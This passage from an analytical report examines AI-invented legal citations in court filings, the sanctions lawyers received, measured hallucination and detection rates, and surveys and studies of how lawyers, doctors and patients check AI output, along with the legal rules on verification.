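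In a third case, the patent dispute *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2026), the lawyers had 24 days to answer their opponent's motions. Sandeep Seth, who drafted most of the two faulty briefs with generative AI, explained that his mother and aunt were in hospital at the time and died soon afterwards. The US District Court for the District of Kansas noted that the lawyers had not asked for an extension and had apparently never discussed one.

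These explanations are weak evidence that time pressure caused the errors. Lawyers gave them to judges who were deciding on a penalty, and an illness or a deadline is a better excuse than indifference. Lawyers who faced the same pressure and checked every citation don't appear in the records. The orders show that a deadline is often less fixed than it seems. A short extension might have given Desmarais time to check his quotations, but he would have had to ask the judge for it, whereas he could skip the check without anyone noticing at first.

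### Several lawyers and no check

In the patent case, five lawyers were responsible for the two briefs they signed. Seth's task was to draft, review and finalise both. Michael Doell drafted some sections of one, and Kenneth Kula worked on a different response. Christopher Joe, the lead lawyer, did not look at either brief before filing. David Cooper, the local lawyer in Kansas, received the drafts on the day they were due and read them in full. He noticed nothing wrong with the quotations or citations, so he relied on Seth and Doell for their accuracy.

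Cooper only reviewed the text, and reading alone could not have exposed most of the errors. One brief cited a case against the City of Topeka that does not exist. It also cited a real decision, *Liquid Dynamics*, to argue that a court may admit an expert who had misread a patent's terms, but the appeal court in that case had upheld the exclusion of expert evidence for that reason. Five signatures on a brief may make it seem less necessary to open the decisions it cites.

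The opposing side found the errors. The court held that all five lawyers had broken the rule on signing court papers. Minnesota Lawyer's *Kansas federal judge penalizes 5 lawyers for AI-generated fake legal citations* (2026) reports fines of $1,000 to $5,000. According to Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief*, Joe and Kula had to pay $3,000 each and Cooper $1,000, so the $5,000 fine must have been Seth's. The court did not penalize Doell. Seth also had to report himself to the disciplinary authorities, and Joe had to certify his firm's procedures for keeping future filings accurate.

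Large firms make the same mistakes, even though they have more people who could check. In 2025 Latham & Watkins was defending Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, against music publishers. *AI 'hallucinations' are a growing problem for the legal profession* (Hiltzik, 2025) reports that an expert's statement in the case cited a paper with the wrong title and authors, which Claude had supplied. The expert or the firm's lawyers could have caught this by opening the paper. Each may have assumed the other had done so, though this is unclear from the published accounts. The firm called it an honest citation mistake. In April 2026 another large firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, apologised to a judge for about three dozen errors, including invented passages from real cases, according to Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026).

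### How often chatbots invent citations

*Who Checks the Citations?* combined its own search with other public data and found more than 1,000 court filings with invented citations. The study also measured how often ChatGPT invents citations by giving 92 prompts to eight versions, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, each of which had been the default for free users. The prompts asked for documents like those in which courts had found false citations. The study checked more than 8,000 citations and counted a citation as false if no such case existed or if the name belonged to a different case.

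About 25% of citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o in 2024, but it was 6.57% for GPT-5.1, a statistically significant increase. If errors occur independently, the chance that the lawyer's fourteen-citation brief in the opening example contains at least one false citation is about 16% at the lower rate and 61% at the higher one. Neither rate includes real cases that the model misquoted or misrepresented.

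The newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones. Half of the cases GPT-3.5 cited had more than 500 later citations, while the median for one GPT-4o version was 105. An experienced lawyer may notice from memory when a brief misstates a landmark decision, but has to look up an obscure one.

The researchers concluded that the problem would not correct itself as models improved. That was a reasonable reading of their results, but GPT-5.1 dates from 2025. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* summarises a Nature report on a later test of 20 models released up to late 2026. The newest models never, or almost never, cited non-existent academic sources. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of legal citations with the latest models, but the rate for GPT-5.1 is probably a poor guide to how these models perform.

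Specialist software for lawyers had high error rates in the past too. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Magesh and colleagues reported in 2025 that legal research tools that draw on a database hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Those figures are for older products and aren't comparable with the Princeton percentages, because the studies used different tools and tasks. Lawyers still get into trouble with such products. In April 2026, a US appeals court dealt with a brief whose author had used CoCounsel, a legal AI tool sold by the owner of Westlaw.

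### Software that looks for false citations

A model that searches a legal database can compare a citation with an independent source, which ChatGPT did not do for Schwartz. To test this, the Princeton researchers took 1,000 excerpts from briefs written before 2022 and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 statements by language models about what a court had decided, many of them wrong. The next table lists their five types of error and the share of each that GPT-5 found when it could search legal databases and the web.

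| Type of error | What is wrong | Found by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | The reference leads to no case | 100% |
| Mismatched name | The name and the reference belong to different cases | 100% |
| Wrong page | The case is right but the page does not support the point | 52.8% |
| Misquotation | The quoted words are not in the decision | 95.2% |
| Misrepresentation | The decision does not support the claim | 83.2% |

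The perfect score for non-existent citations is probably higher than it would be for real hallucinations. The researchers created these citations using law report series that do not exist, so a checker could recognise some as false without looking anything up. A real hallucination such as *Varghese* cites a genuine series. The paper concludes that misrepresented content was the hardest type for every system, but in this breakdown most systems, including GPT-5, had more trouble with wrong page numbers. Free copies of court decisions often lack the official page numbers.

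Overall, GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged were actually wrong. The first figure is its recall and the second its precision. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For GPT-5 this gives 55.0%. The 68.8% in the paper's conclusion is for Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.8, which found fewer errors than GPT-5 (62.8%), but 76.1% of its warnings were correct. For every 100 errors in the test, GPT-5 would find about 84 and raise 122 false alarms, while Claude Code would find about 63 and raise 20.

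A real brief should contain a far smaller share of errors than the test, in which about a quarter of the citations were wrong. Suppose that five of a brief's 100 citations are wrong and that false alarms rise in proportion to the number of correct citations. GPT-5 would find about four of the errors and raise 38 false alarms, while Claude Code would find three and raise six. At five minutes per warning, checking GPT-5's list would take three and a half hours and checking Claude Code's would take about 45 minutes. A lawyer with one hour left would do better with Claude Code, even though it would miss two errors and GPT-5 only about one.

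Many of the false alarms came from gaps in the free database that the systems searched. The test included 132 correct citations that could not be found in this database. GPT-5 flagged a quarter of them as false, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, flagged two thirds. Schwartz had made the opposite mistake when he could not find an invented case and assumed the records were incomplete.

GPT-5 also had a limit of 30 steps per excerpt, which worked much like a deadline. It used all 30 in 29.5% of excerpts, often after repeating a search that had already failed. More than a third of the missed errors that the researchers examined were in citations it had not finished checking. The problem would probably be worse with whole briefs, which are much longer than these excerpts. However, the software also found more than ten mistakes in the original briefs, such as misspelt case names, that people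 had made before chatbots existed.

### What the database of cases can and cannot show

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps the main public record of court cases involving false AI output, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such output, and a few in which AI use was only alleged. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports a total of 2,334 cases as of November 23, 2026.

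Most entries in the database involve people without a lawyer. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries on October 12, of which 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. The share is higher in a smaller British collection, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, in which Lee (2026) attributes 64 of 100 confirmed or suspected incidents to people without a lawyer and 18 to lawyers. Lee warns that these figures are not error rates.

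Nobody knows how many filings people wrote with AI and checked properly, so the database cannot show how often checking fails. Its 587 incidents would be alarming if lawyers had filed 10,000 AI-assisted briefs, but a very good record if they had filed ten million. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered. He may be right, but that depends on the unknown total.

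The database also leaves out errors that nobody noticed. Charlotin told Hiltzik, "I can only cover cases where people got caught." It probably misses a larger share of misrepresented cases than of invented ones, which are easier to expose. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) summarises an analysis of 3,609 errors from the database, of which 53% were invented citations, 26% misrepresented real cases and 20% were false quotations. If judges and opponents caught half of the invented cases but only one in 20 of the misrepresented ones, misrepresentation would be about five times as common as invention in court filings, even though it is half as common in the database.

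The mix of errors may also be changing. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites a federal appeals court's remark in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. If models invent fewer cases but still misread real ones, recorded incidents will fall faster than errors.

Robert reports a fall in the number of cases. The database had 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth by late November. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools. Part of it may disappear as he finds older cases. The database grew by 150 cases between October 10 and November 23 but had only 117 from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the added cases must have been from earlier quarters. The Princeton researchers' steadily rising graph is consistent with the decline because it shows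 a running total, which grows even when each quarter has fewer cases than the last.

### Whether sanctions deter

It is unclear from these records whether sanctions have worked. The penalty in *Mata* made news in June 2023. By Vaquill's count, the American entries involving lawyers rose from four that year to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. The rise suggests that sanctions have not worked, but lawyers' use of AI grew over the same period and judges learned what to look for, so the numbers might have been higher without sanctions. A lawyer who began to check every citation after reading about *Mata* would not appear in these records.

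Scientific American describes an Alabama lawyer who promised the court that he would not cite invented cases again, then cited more of them in the next sentence. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* recounts another case, in which a lawyer who had to explain 13 fake citations included more false ones in the explanation. Even a judge's direct attention did not deter these two lawyers, but their cases do not show how often deterrence fails.

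The best evidence that fines and discipline deter lawyers is their shrinking share of the cases in the database. Judges seldom fine people without a lawyer, so deterrence should reduce lawyers' share. In May 2025 lawyers were responsible for slightly more than half of the 99 cases then on Charlotin's worldwide list, according to Hiltzik, compared with 39% of the American entries in October 2026. The Princeton researchers also report that the share of people without a lawyer has risen every year. Deterrence may explain the shift, but lawyers may also have bought better software, or more people without a lawyer may have started using chatbots.

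The fines are small. Only 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers list a sum of money, and the median is $3,000. Suppose a full check of a brief takes two hours of a lawyer's time, worth $600. A $3,000 fine would justify the check only if an unchecked brief had more than a 20% chance of leading to one. At the best 2024 model's error rate, a brief with fourteen citations has a 16% chance of containing a false one, so the fine would not justify the check even if judges caught every error.

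The most any lawyer lost in Vaquill's count is about $110,000, and in June 2026 an appeals court suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months. Judges in that case and another wrote that the lawyers might have received lighter penalties if they had been more open about what had happened. This gives lawyers a strong reason to confess quickly, but those who expect an apology to reduce the fine have less reason to check citations beforehand.

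Heavier penalties would do little for people without a lawyer, who may not know that a chatbot can invent a case and may have no good way to look one up. One Canadian tribunal pointed out that they can check a case with just "a simple search on CanLII", a free database of the country's court decisions. The Princeton researchers note that American courts can't assume that checking is this easy, because free databases there are incomplete and do not show whether a later court has overruled a decision.

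## Surveys, interviews and users' own accounts

Many people who use AI for a legal problem never appear in court records, but some of them post about it on Reddit, a public discussion site. In *Credible, Not Always Correct*, Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) analysed 153 posts from January 2023 to January 2026 in which people described using AI for a real legal problem, along with 5,341 reactions to those posts.

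### Checks that people mention on Reddit

About 17% of the posts mention an independent check, meaning the user consulted another model, an authoritative legal source or a professional. Fifteen posts (9.8%) describe comparing several models, so only about a dozen others mention a legal source or a professional. In about 30 posts (19.6%), the user asked other Reddit users to comment on the AI's answer before acting on it. At least about 63% of the posts mention neither kind of check.

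Those people may still have checked the advice. Someone telling the story of how she got her deposit back may leave out the evening she spent reading the tenancy rules. Owens and colleagues therefore treat their figure as a minimum. If only half of the people who made an independent check mentioned it, the true share would be about 34%. The minimum applies only to these posts, because people who write about their legal problems on Reddit may check more or less than people who don't.

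Some users may also have had little reason to check. In 77% of the posts, AI helped draft documents such as demand letters. One landlord waived a fee within minutes of receiving a formal letter that cited the law. A letter like that can work because it looks like a lawyer's, even if the law in it is wrong. It is less likely to work on someone who can look up the law. Users reported a good outcome in 50% of disputes where the other side had no lawyer and 26% of disputes where the other side had one. These figures come from only 18 and 31 posts, and disputes that involve lawyers may be harder to win anyway.

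How much a user learns by asking Reddit depends on which forum she asks in. Only about 5% of the reactions written by people appeared in the three legal forums. About two thirds of those legal-forum reactions discussed the substance of the problem, compared with 11% in the technology forums, where a third were off topic. Someone who knows housing law can check a letter, but a stranger's remark that it looks good only adds another opinion.

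### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

Some users, including patients, compare answers from different models. One Reddit user described making models "argue with each other" to expose errors. *Patients and Caregivers Leveraging AI to Improve Their Health Care Journey* recommends trying more than one tool and describes a woman who put the same question about MRI results to ChatGPT and Claude. In *Health-Related Generative AI Use Alongside and Beyond Professional Care*, an analysis of Reddit posts about health, one user noticed that Gemini had suggested a disease that ChatGPT did not mention.

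A disagreement like this shows the user that at least one answer may be wrong or incomplete, but not which one. Agreement is less informative than it seems, because models can make the same mistakes. Suppose that two models each get 10% of yes-or-no legal questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of questions and both are right on 81%, so when they agree, the chance that they are wrong is 1.2%. If the second model also gets wrong half of the questions that the first does, both are wrong on 5% and both are right on 85%, and that chance rises to 5.6%.

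Owens and colleagues did not measure how often the models made the same mistakes, so the true overlap could be smaller or larger than half. Some overlap is likely, because developers train their models on much of the same text, and two chatbots that search the web may find the same outdated page. Lay people also often leave out facts the model needs, as Bean and colleagues found, and someone who pastes the same incomplete question into two chatbots may get the same wrong answer from both.

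### What patients report

Surveys reach people who would never post on Reddit, but few include direct questions about checking. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) did include them, and 94.7% of the chatbot users surveyed said they verified answers some but not all of the time. Another 39 people said they never did, and 14 said they always did. "Some of the time" covers people who rarely check as well as people who almost always do, so the figure gives little indication of how many answers go unchecked.

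KFF (2026), a US health policy organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March 2026, including 407 who had used AI for information about their physical health in the past year. Of these users, 58% said they had later followed up with a doctor or other provider. But patients can see a doctor without mentioning the AI information. In *Patient and Family Perspectives on Generative AI Tools in Rare Diseases*, 90 of 115 respondents had not discussed AI-generated information with a health professional, although people with rare diseases tend to see doctors often.

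Younger users were less likely to follow up with a doctor. Among all adults under 30, 36% had used AI for their physical health and 21% had done so without seeing a doctor afterwards, so more than half of the users in this age group did not follow up. Many may have had no easy way to do so. Of the under-30s who had used AI for physical or mental health, 38% gave the lack of a regular provider or an appointment as a major reason for using it.

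A second poll by KFF (2026) surveyed 2,480 adults in May and found that 56% were confident they could tell whether health information from a chatbot was true or false. The figure was 69% among people who used AI for health at least monthly. The poll also asked people who got health information from social media how often they verified it with a doctor, and 36% said at least most of the time. KFF published no equivalent figure for AI.

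Among recent surveys, the one West Health and Gallup ran between October and December 2025 best avoids vague questions about habits. They asked more than 5,500 US adults about the past 30 days, which people can remember more easily than they can describe what they usually do. Raynes and Maese report in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* that 14% of recent users had skipped a visit to a provider in that time because of AI advice. Only 4% strongly trusted the accuracy of such advice, and 34% distrusted it. Raynes and Maese do not report whether the people who skipped a visit compared the advice with anything else first.

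Speed is one of the main reasons people ask chatbots for advice. In KFF's first poll, 65% of users named quick information or support as a major reason. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, in which about four in five of those who used chatbots for health did so to get information quickly. PBS quotes an assistant principal who sometimes works 70 hours a week and uses ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot to decide whether to take time off for an appointment. She turned to AI because she had no time to see a doctor, who could check the answer for her.

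### How the wording changes doctors' answers

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covers 1,692 American physicians who responded in January and February. Of these, 72% said they currently used AI for at least one purpose in their practice, and 19% said they used it to draft replies to patients. More than a quarter had received no training in AI from any source. The report gives no figure for how often physicians check AI output.

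Smaller surveys do include questions about checking. They include *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Medical Training* and a Pakistani survey by Sajjad, Mirza and colleagues (2026), in *The Verification Gap*. Their results appear to conflict because their questions differ.

| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* | 56 regular AI users at a Romanian hospital, January to March 2026 | The percentage of outputs they verified line by line | 70% on average |
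| *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Medical Training* | Medical students and residents who use generative AI | How often they cross-referenced AI output with validated textbooks or sources | 67% did so most of the time or always |
| Sajjad and colleagues | 373 medical students, doctors and faculty in Pakistan, May 2026 | Which statement described their approach in academic work | 59% usually did not verify |

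The Pakistani respondents were describing academic work, not patient care. The statement that 59% of them chose combined two claims, that they used AI mainly to save time and effort and that they usually did not verify its output. No option exactly fit someone who used AI to save time but often checked it. Almost 94% of respondents also said they had come across AI information that proved wrong when verified, so at least half of the sample must have reported both that they usually didn't verify and that they had come across such an error.

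Sajjad and colleagues also asked what respondents would do after finding one invented reference in an AI-written text. They found that 54% would delete that reference and keep using the rest, and 27% would verify everything that remained. Deleting only that reference is risky if a model that invents one tends to invent others. When asked to choose, 50% put speed first even if some risk remained, and 21% put reliability first.

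In the Romanian hospital, 64% of regular users had encountered an AI error that could have affected a patient if left uncorrected. Users who trusted AI more tended to verify less of its output (correlation −0.31). Trust may make people check less, but people who check more may also lose trust because they find more errors.

### Lawyers' surveys and public defenders' doubts

Surveys of lawyers cover AI use and trust more than checking. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) reports on more than 700 lawyers. LawNext's *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year* (2026) describes a survey from September and October 2025 in which nearly 70% of more than 1,300 legal professionals said they used generative AI at work. According to the D.C. Bar, the same survey found that 54% of firms had no structured training in AI. The American Bar Association's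 *ABA Journal* reports that worries about accuracy, reliability and security keep most firms from relying on AI completely.

Artificial Lawyer's *Legal AI Access at 83%, But Trust Issues Remain* (2026) reports a more relevant survey of more than 200 legal leaders. Only 22% had high trust in AI output, and about 70% of outputs needed edits or extensive rework. As with doctors' edits to AI drafts, the amount of rework doesn't show how much lawyers verified. The company behind the survey, Factor, sells legal services that combine AI with human reviewers, so it benefits if lawyers believe AI output needs review.

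A limited search found no recent survey that asked patients, doctors or lawyers whether they had checked the last AI answer they acted on, and what they had checked it against. People could answer this more accurately than a question about their habits, and their responses would distinguish those who opened a source from those who only reread the AI's answer.

Public defenders, who represent people too poor to hire a lawyer, have heavy caseloads and could gain a great deal from faster research. But *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (Stammbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 85% of those interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) doubted that AI could reliably verify research.

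Stammbach and colleagues worked with New Jersey's public defender's office, where experienced lawyers put 100 questions to NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user supplies. The lawyers found problems in 66% of the answers. Some answers contained invented or incorrect references, but others were only incomplete or too wordy, so fewer than 66% were false. The researchers then built a tool that finds passages in the office's past briefs instead of writing an answer. Of the passages defenders rated, they judged 66% relevant. A busy lawyer can dismiss an irrelevant passage more quickly than a wrong answer, which may look sound until she checks it.

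### What clinicians mean by checking

Interviews show that doctors who say in surveys that they check AI output may mean many different things. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, American and Dutch physicians described relying on their own knowledge or gut feeling, rereading the output, asking the model further questions and looking at its references. Rereading the output or asking the same model again does not count as verification. German trainees interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* most often compared the output with guidelines and other clinical resources. One trainee said they could notice an error only if they had enough prior knowledge.

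In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) watched 12 American clinicians think aloud while working through two complex cases based on real patients. In 86% of the encounters, the clinicians used the model to look up facts such as doses, and in 70% they scanned the answer for a particular number or phrase. One clinician, who was looking only for the part that confirmed the plan, said, "I'm not actually reading all of this". Others stopped while the answer was still on the screen, saying things like "that's enough".

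This looks like satisficing, and Rahdari and colleagues connect it to Simon's work, but their questionnaire results seem to conflict with that interpretation. Clinicians who scored as "maximizers", who search for the best option, tended to stop at the first confirming cue, while those who scored as satisficers engaged more with the model's reasoning. One explanation is that the maximizers had already decided and wanted only confirmation, while the satisficers were still choosing. The group was small, so the difference could also be due to chance.

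Scanning for confirmation saves time, but a clinician who stops reading after finding the right dose may miss a warning two paragraphs later. Five of the 12 clinicians had to write a note to a specialist before using the model, and then gave it the note as a prompt. They examined the answers more critically, checking whether the model had identified the main problem. This agrees with the experiments in which people overrelied less after first answering on their own, although the groups were very small and writing the note took extra work.

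Experience may also affect how people check. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that predicts patients' risks and displays the data behind each prediction. Among 16 clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics, senior staff explored the data more and challenged the system's logic, while junior staff used it to organise their own analysis. Clinicians were more confident with the system, but their diagnoses were about as accurate as without it, so the study does not show that the extra probing by senior staff caught more errors.

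### Comparing self-reports with experiments

People often describe their checking as better than it is in experiments. In Biro and colleagues' study, 90% of the physicians called the AI drafts trustworthy after missing two thirds of the planted errors. Most regular users in KFF's poll were confident that they could recognise false health information, but lay people in Shekar and colleagues' experiment judged 87% of the low-accuracy answers valid.

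Physicians in surveys may accurately report how much they read and still overlook many errors. Suppose a doctor reads 70% of AI drafts line by line, as the Romanian clinicians reported, and notices half of the errors in those drafts but none in the rest. She would correct 35% of all errors and miss 65%, which is close to the miss rate Biro and colleagues recorded.

Exaggeration is harder to rule out when people describe looking things up. Two thirds of the medical students and residents said they usually checked AI output against validated sources, while participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment opened a link for only 26% of the answers that included one. The students had professional reasons to check and the participants were answering trivia-like questions for a study, so some of the gap probably reflects a real difference in behavior. To measure how much is exaggeration, researchers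 would have to ask people how often they check and compare their answers with logs of what they opened.

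## What medical and legal rules require of the checker

Rules about checking can require four things. For a brief that cites fourteen cases, a rule could require that every citation is correct (a result), that the lawyer looks up each case (a procedure), that she certifies having done so (a record), or that her software lets her open each case (the ability to check). Meeting one requirement does not guarantee that the others are met. A lawyer can look up every case and misread one, or sign a certificate without looking up anything.

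### A reasonable inquiry before signing

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a paper filed in a US federal civil case, with or without legal training, certifies that its legal arguments are not frivolous and that its factual claims have supporting evidence or probably will. The signer must first make an inquiry that is "reasonable under the circumstances", but the rule doesn't specify the steps.

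Rule 11 sets an objective standard. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Business Guides* (1991) that a 1983 amendment removed the earlier subjective test. An honest belief that a chatbot cannot invent cases therefore does not make an inquiry reasonable. Honesty can still matter when a judge raises the problem without a request from the other side, because federal courts in New York then generally require bad faith before they impose Rule 11 sanctions. That is why the orders in *Mata* and *Kaur* discuss at length what the lawyers knew.

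Jenner & Block's *Sanctions Under Rule 11*, a law firm's guide from 2010, collects decisions on how much inquiry the rule requires. A lawyer does not have to be certain, and one appeals court held that she need not take steps that cost more than they are worth, which is close to the cost-benefit rule described earlier. At $300 an hour, a one-minute search for a case costs $5. If a false citation would certainly bring a $3,000 fine, the search is worth making whenever the chance that the case is fake exceeds one in 600, even without counting harm to the client.

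Courts also expect lawyers to use evidence they can easily get. In a copyright dispute over Barbie dolls, an appeals court faulted a lawyer who could have found what he needed by examining the dolls' heads. Another court held that a lawyer breaks the rule by relying entirely on a colleague to evaluate the facts and prepare the complaint. Under that decision, Peter LoDuca's trust in Steven Schwartz would have been a weak defence, however long they had worked together.

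Courts disagree about whether to punish a lawyer who checks nothing but turns out to be right. According to Jenner & Block, the Third Circuit appeals court (which includes Pennsylvania and New Jersey) allows sanctions for an inadequate inquiry even if the complaint proves justified by "the stroke of luck", but the Ninth Circuit (which includes California and other western states) does not punish a lawyer for a well-founded complaint, however little she investigated.

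The Third Circuit's approach would catch more skipped checks, but only if someone asked how the lawyer had worked. Suppose 100 lawyers file AI-written briefs without checking them, and five of the briefs contain a false citation. A rule against false citations would cover at most those five, while a rule requiring checks would cover all 100, but nobody has much reason to investigate the 95 lawyers whose briefs contain no false citations.

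### Does a deadline excuse a missed check?

The committee that drafted the 1983 amendment listed the time available as one factor in whether an inquiry was reasonable. In *Cooter & Gell v. Hartmarx* (1990), the Supreme Court agreed that a lawyer with a few days left to sue may investigate less than one with months. Jenner & Block describe an appeal in which the court reversed sanctions because the lawyer had less than 24 hours to investigate and write. In another, the appeals court faulted the trial judge for ignoring how little time the lawyer had.

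Courts are less forgiving when lawyers cause their own shortage of time. One lawyer blamed an approaching deadline for filing suit, but he had gone almost three months without properly investigating the case, and the court rejected the excuse. A lawyer who leaves checking an AI draft until the last evening is in much the same position.

All these decisions predate generative AI, and most concern investigations before a lawsuit. A client whose time to sue runs out tomorrow may lose the claim, so it makes sense to let her lawyer file on incomplete evidence. A citation is different because the lawyer can delete it. The lawyer in the opening example could cut the five cases she has no time to verify. The brief might be weaker, but the deadline does not force her to cite a case she has not read.

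A deadline is a reasonable excuse for shallow research but a poor one for an unchecked citation. It is a better excuse for missing an adverse decision that the model left out. Cutting cases from a filing does not reveal one, and a search for one has no obvious end. If a lawyer spent her last half hour looking for such a decision and missed it, a court could still find her inquiry reasonable.

Time pressure can also affect the penalty after a judge finds a violation. In *Kaur*, the judge reduced the fine because of the emergency but did not excuse the unchecked quotations.

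### Checking that depends on the tool and the task

The American Bar Association (ABA), the largest US lawyers' organisation, addressed generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 in July 2024. The opinion interprets the ABA's model ethics rules, which states adapt for their own lawyers, but it is not itself binding. Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who wants ideas for an argument may need to check less than one who wants a statement of the law, and good experience with a tool may also justify checking less.

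One of the opinion's examples is a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts. She does not necessarily have to read them all if she has already checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set against the contracts themselves and found them accurate. The opinion does not specify how many contracts she should test. If she tested 30 and found no errors, she could be 95% confident only that the error rate was below about 10%. If she had 500 contracts to summarise, nearly 50 of the summaries could still be faulty.

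An article in the National Law Review calls this part of the opinion inconsistent because the opinion warns that AI tools change quickly and unpredictably, yet lets lawyers rely on past experience with them. The criticism is strongest when a company updates its model without telling users, because a test of last month's version may reveal little about today's. A lawyer could repeat the test after each update, but this takes some of the time the tool was supposed to save.

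The opinion is stricter about court papers. Before filing, lawyers must review the AI's analysis and citations and correct any errors, including a failure to mention a controlling decision. Managers must also set clear policies on AI, and lawyers who bill by the hour may charge for time spent reviewing AI output. Billing for the review removes one financial reason to skip it, but not for lawyers who charge a fixed fee or work for legal aid.

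In June 2025, the High Court in England held in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the official law reports or a reputable publisher's database, before using them in their work. The same duty applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research. The ruling covered two cases. In one, a barrister's written argument cited five cases that do not exist. In the other, a solicitor relied on his client's research and filed papers with 45 citations, 18 of them to non-existent cases.

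*Ayinde* is clearer than Rule 11 about what counts as a check. Asking the chatbot again, as Schwartz did, would not meet the *Ayinde* standard, because a chatbot is not an authoritative source. The court stated no exception for urgent work. It also told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical steps to prevent such errors, and warned that judges in future cases would ask whether they had. These leaders can change a junior lawyer's workload, which she usually cannot do herself.

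### Certificates and disclosure

Some judges want a separate record that a lawyer has checked AI text. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, required lawyers to certify either that they would not use generative AI to draft filings or that a person would check any AI-written language against printed law reports or a traditional legal database. The federal appeals court above him proposed a similar certificate but decided in 2024 not to adopt it. Canada's Federal Court instead asks for a declaration when a document contains AI-generated content. Requirements differ between courts and change often, so a lawyer has to look up each court's current one.

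A lawyer who has checked nothing can still truthfully disclose that she used AI. The disclosure may prompt the judge or opponent to look more closely, but it leaves the checking to them. A certificate at least contains a promise about checking. A lawyer who has signed a statement about invented cases can also hardly claim that she didn't know AI could produce them.

The evidence that certificates prevent errors is thin. Rule 11 already makes every signature a certificate, and the five lawyers in the *Lexos* patent case all signed. A short extra form might remind someone who has forgotten to check, but it will do less for someone who knows the risk and is out of time, because signing takes only seconds. A promise that a person checked the text "for accuracy" also doesn't specify whether she read the decisions or only confirmed that they exist.

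A list of the cited decisions, with the passage that supports each claim, would be harder to produce without checking them. It would also let the judge and the opposing lawyer go straight to each passage. But AI can also write such a list, so someone would still have to open at least some of the sources.

### Checking the other side's citations

Judges have begun to expect lawyers to check their opponents' citations as well as their own. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* traces the trend to *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal decided in September 2025. The court fined the appellant's lawyer $10,000 for invented citations and quotations. It considered the appeal frivolous but refused to award legal fees to the other side because that side's lawyers had not pointed out the false citations.

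Two months later, in *Nuvola v. Wright*, a trial court in Minneapolis called it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked his opponent's citations, which were to cases that do not exist. The court held that lawyers must respond to each other's arguments, and that this includes "a basic cite-check". It did not sanction the lawyer, because he had cited no false cases himself.

A California appeal in March 2026 had a harsher outcome. Joan Pablo Torres Campos wanted shared custody of a dog he had kept with his former partner, Leslie Ann Munoz. Munoz's lawyer cited two invented cases in a letter refusing the request. Torres's lawyer replied without noticing, then drafted a proposed order that cited the same two cases, and the trial judge adopted it. The appeals court agreed that the judge had been wrong to rely on them, but refused to consider the point because Torres's own lawyer had submitted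 the order without verifying the citations.

Two lawyers and a judge handled those citations before anyone caught them. Each had some reason to assume that one of the others had looked them up, and the lawyers in *Lexos* may have made the same assumption.

Thomas Wilkinson, who sits on the ABA's ethics committee, told the ABA Journal that punishing lawyers whose own filings are accurate is "somewhat of a slippery slope". He thinks Rule 11 and the duty not to mislead a court should not apply to someone who didn't sign the faulty filing or make a false statement. His objection fits *Nuvola* better than the dispute over the dog, where Torres's lawyer put the false cases into her own document. April Dawson, a law professor who tracks these decisions, replies that representing a client properly includes reading the cases the other side relies on.

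Dawson's argument is persuasive for the main cases in a brief, which a careful opponent would read anyway, but less so for a citation to a routine point. Wilkinson says that lawyers used to look up only the citations that seemed odd or questionable. Confirming that 20 cases exist takes about 20 minutes, or $100 at $300 an hour. Reading all 20 at 12 minutes each takes four hours and costs $1,200, which the client pays because someone else might have been careless. *Nuvola* calls for only the basic check, which seems a fair limit.

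An opponent can also be a better second checker than a colleague, because she gains from finding an error and has no reason to trust the author. The duty works poorly when one side has no lawyer. A tenant who receives a landlord's brief may not know how to look up a case. The landlord's lawyer, in turn, has to check whatever the tenant's chatbot produced, and people without lawyers account for most of the recorded incidents.

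### Software that lets a professional check

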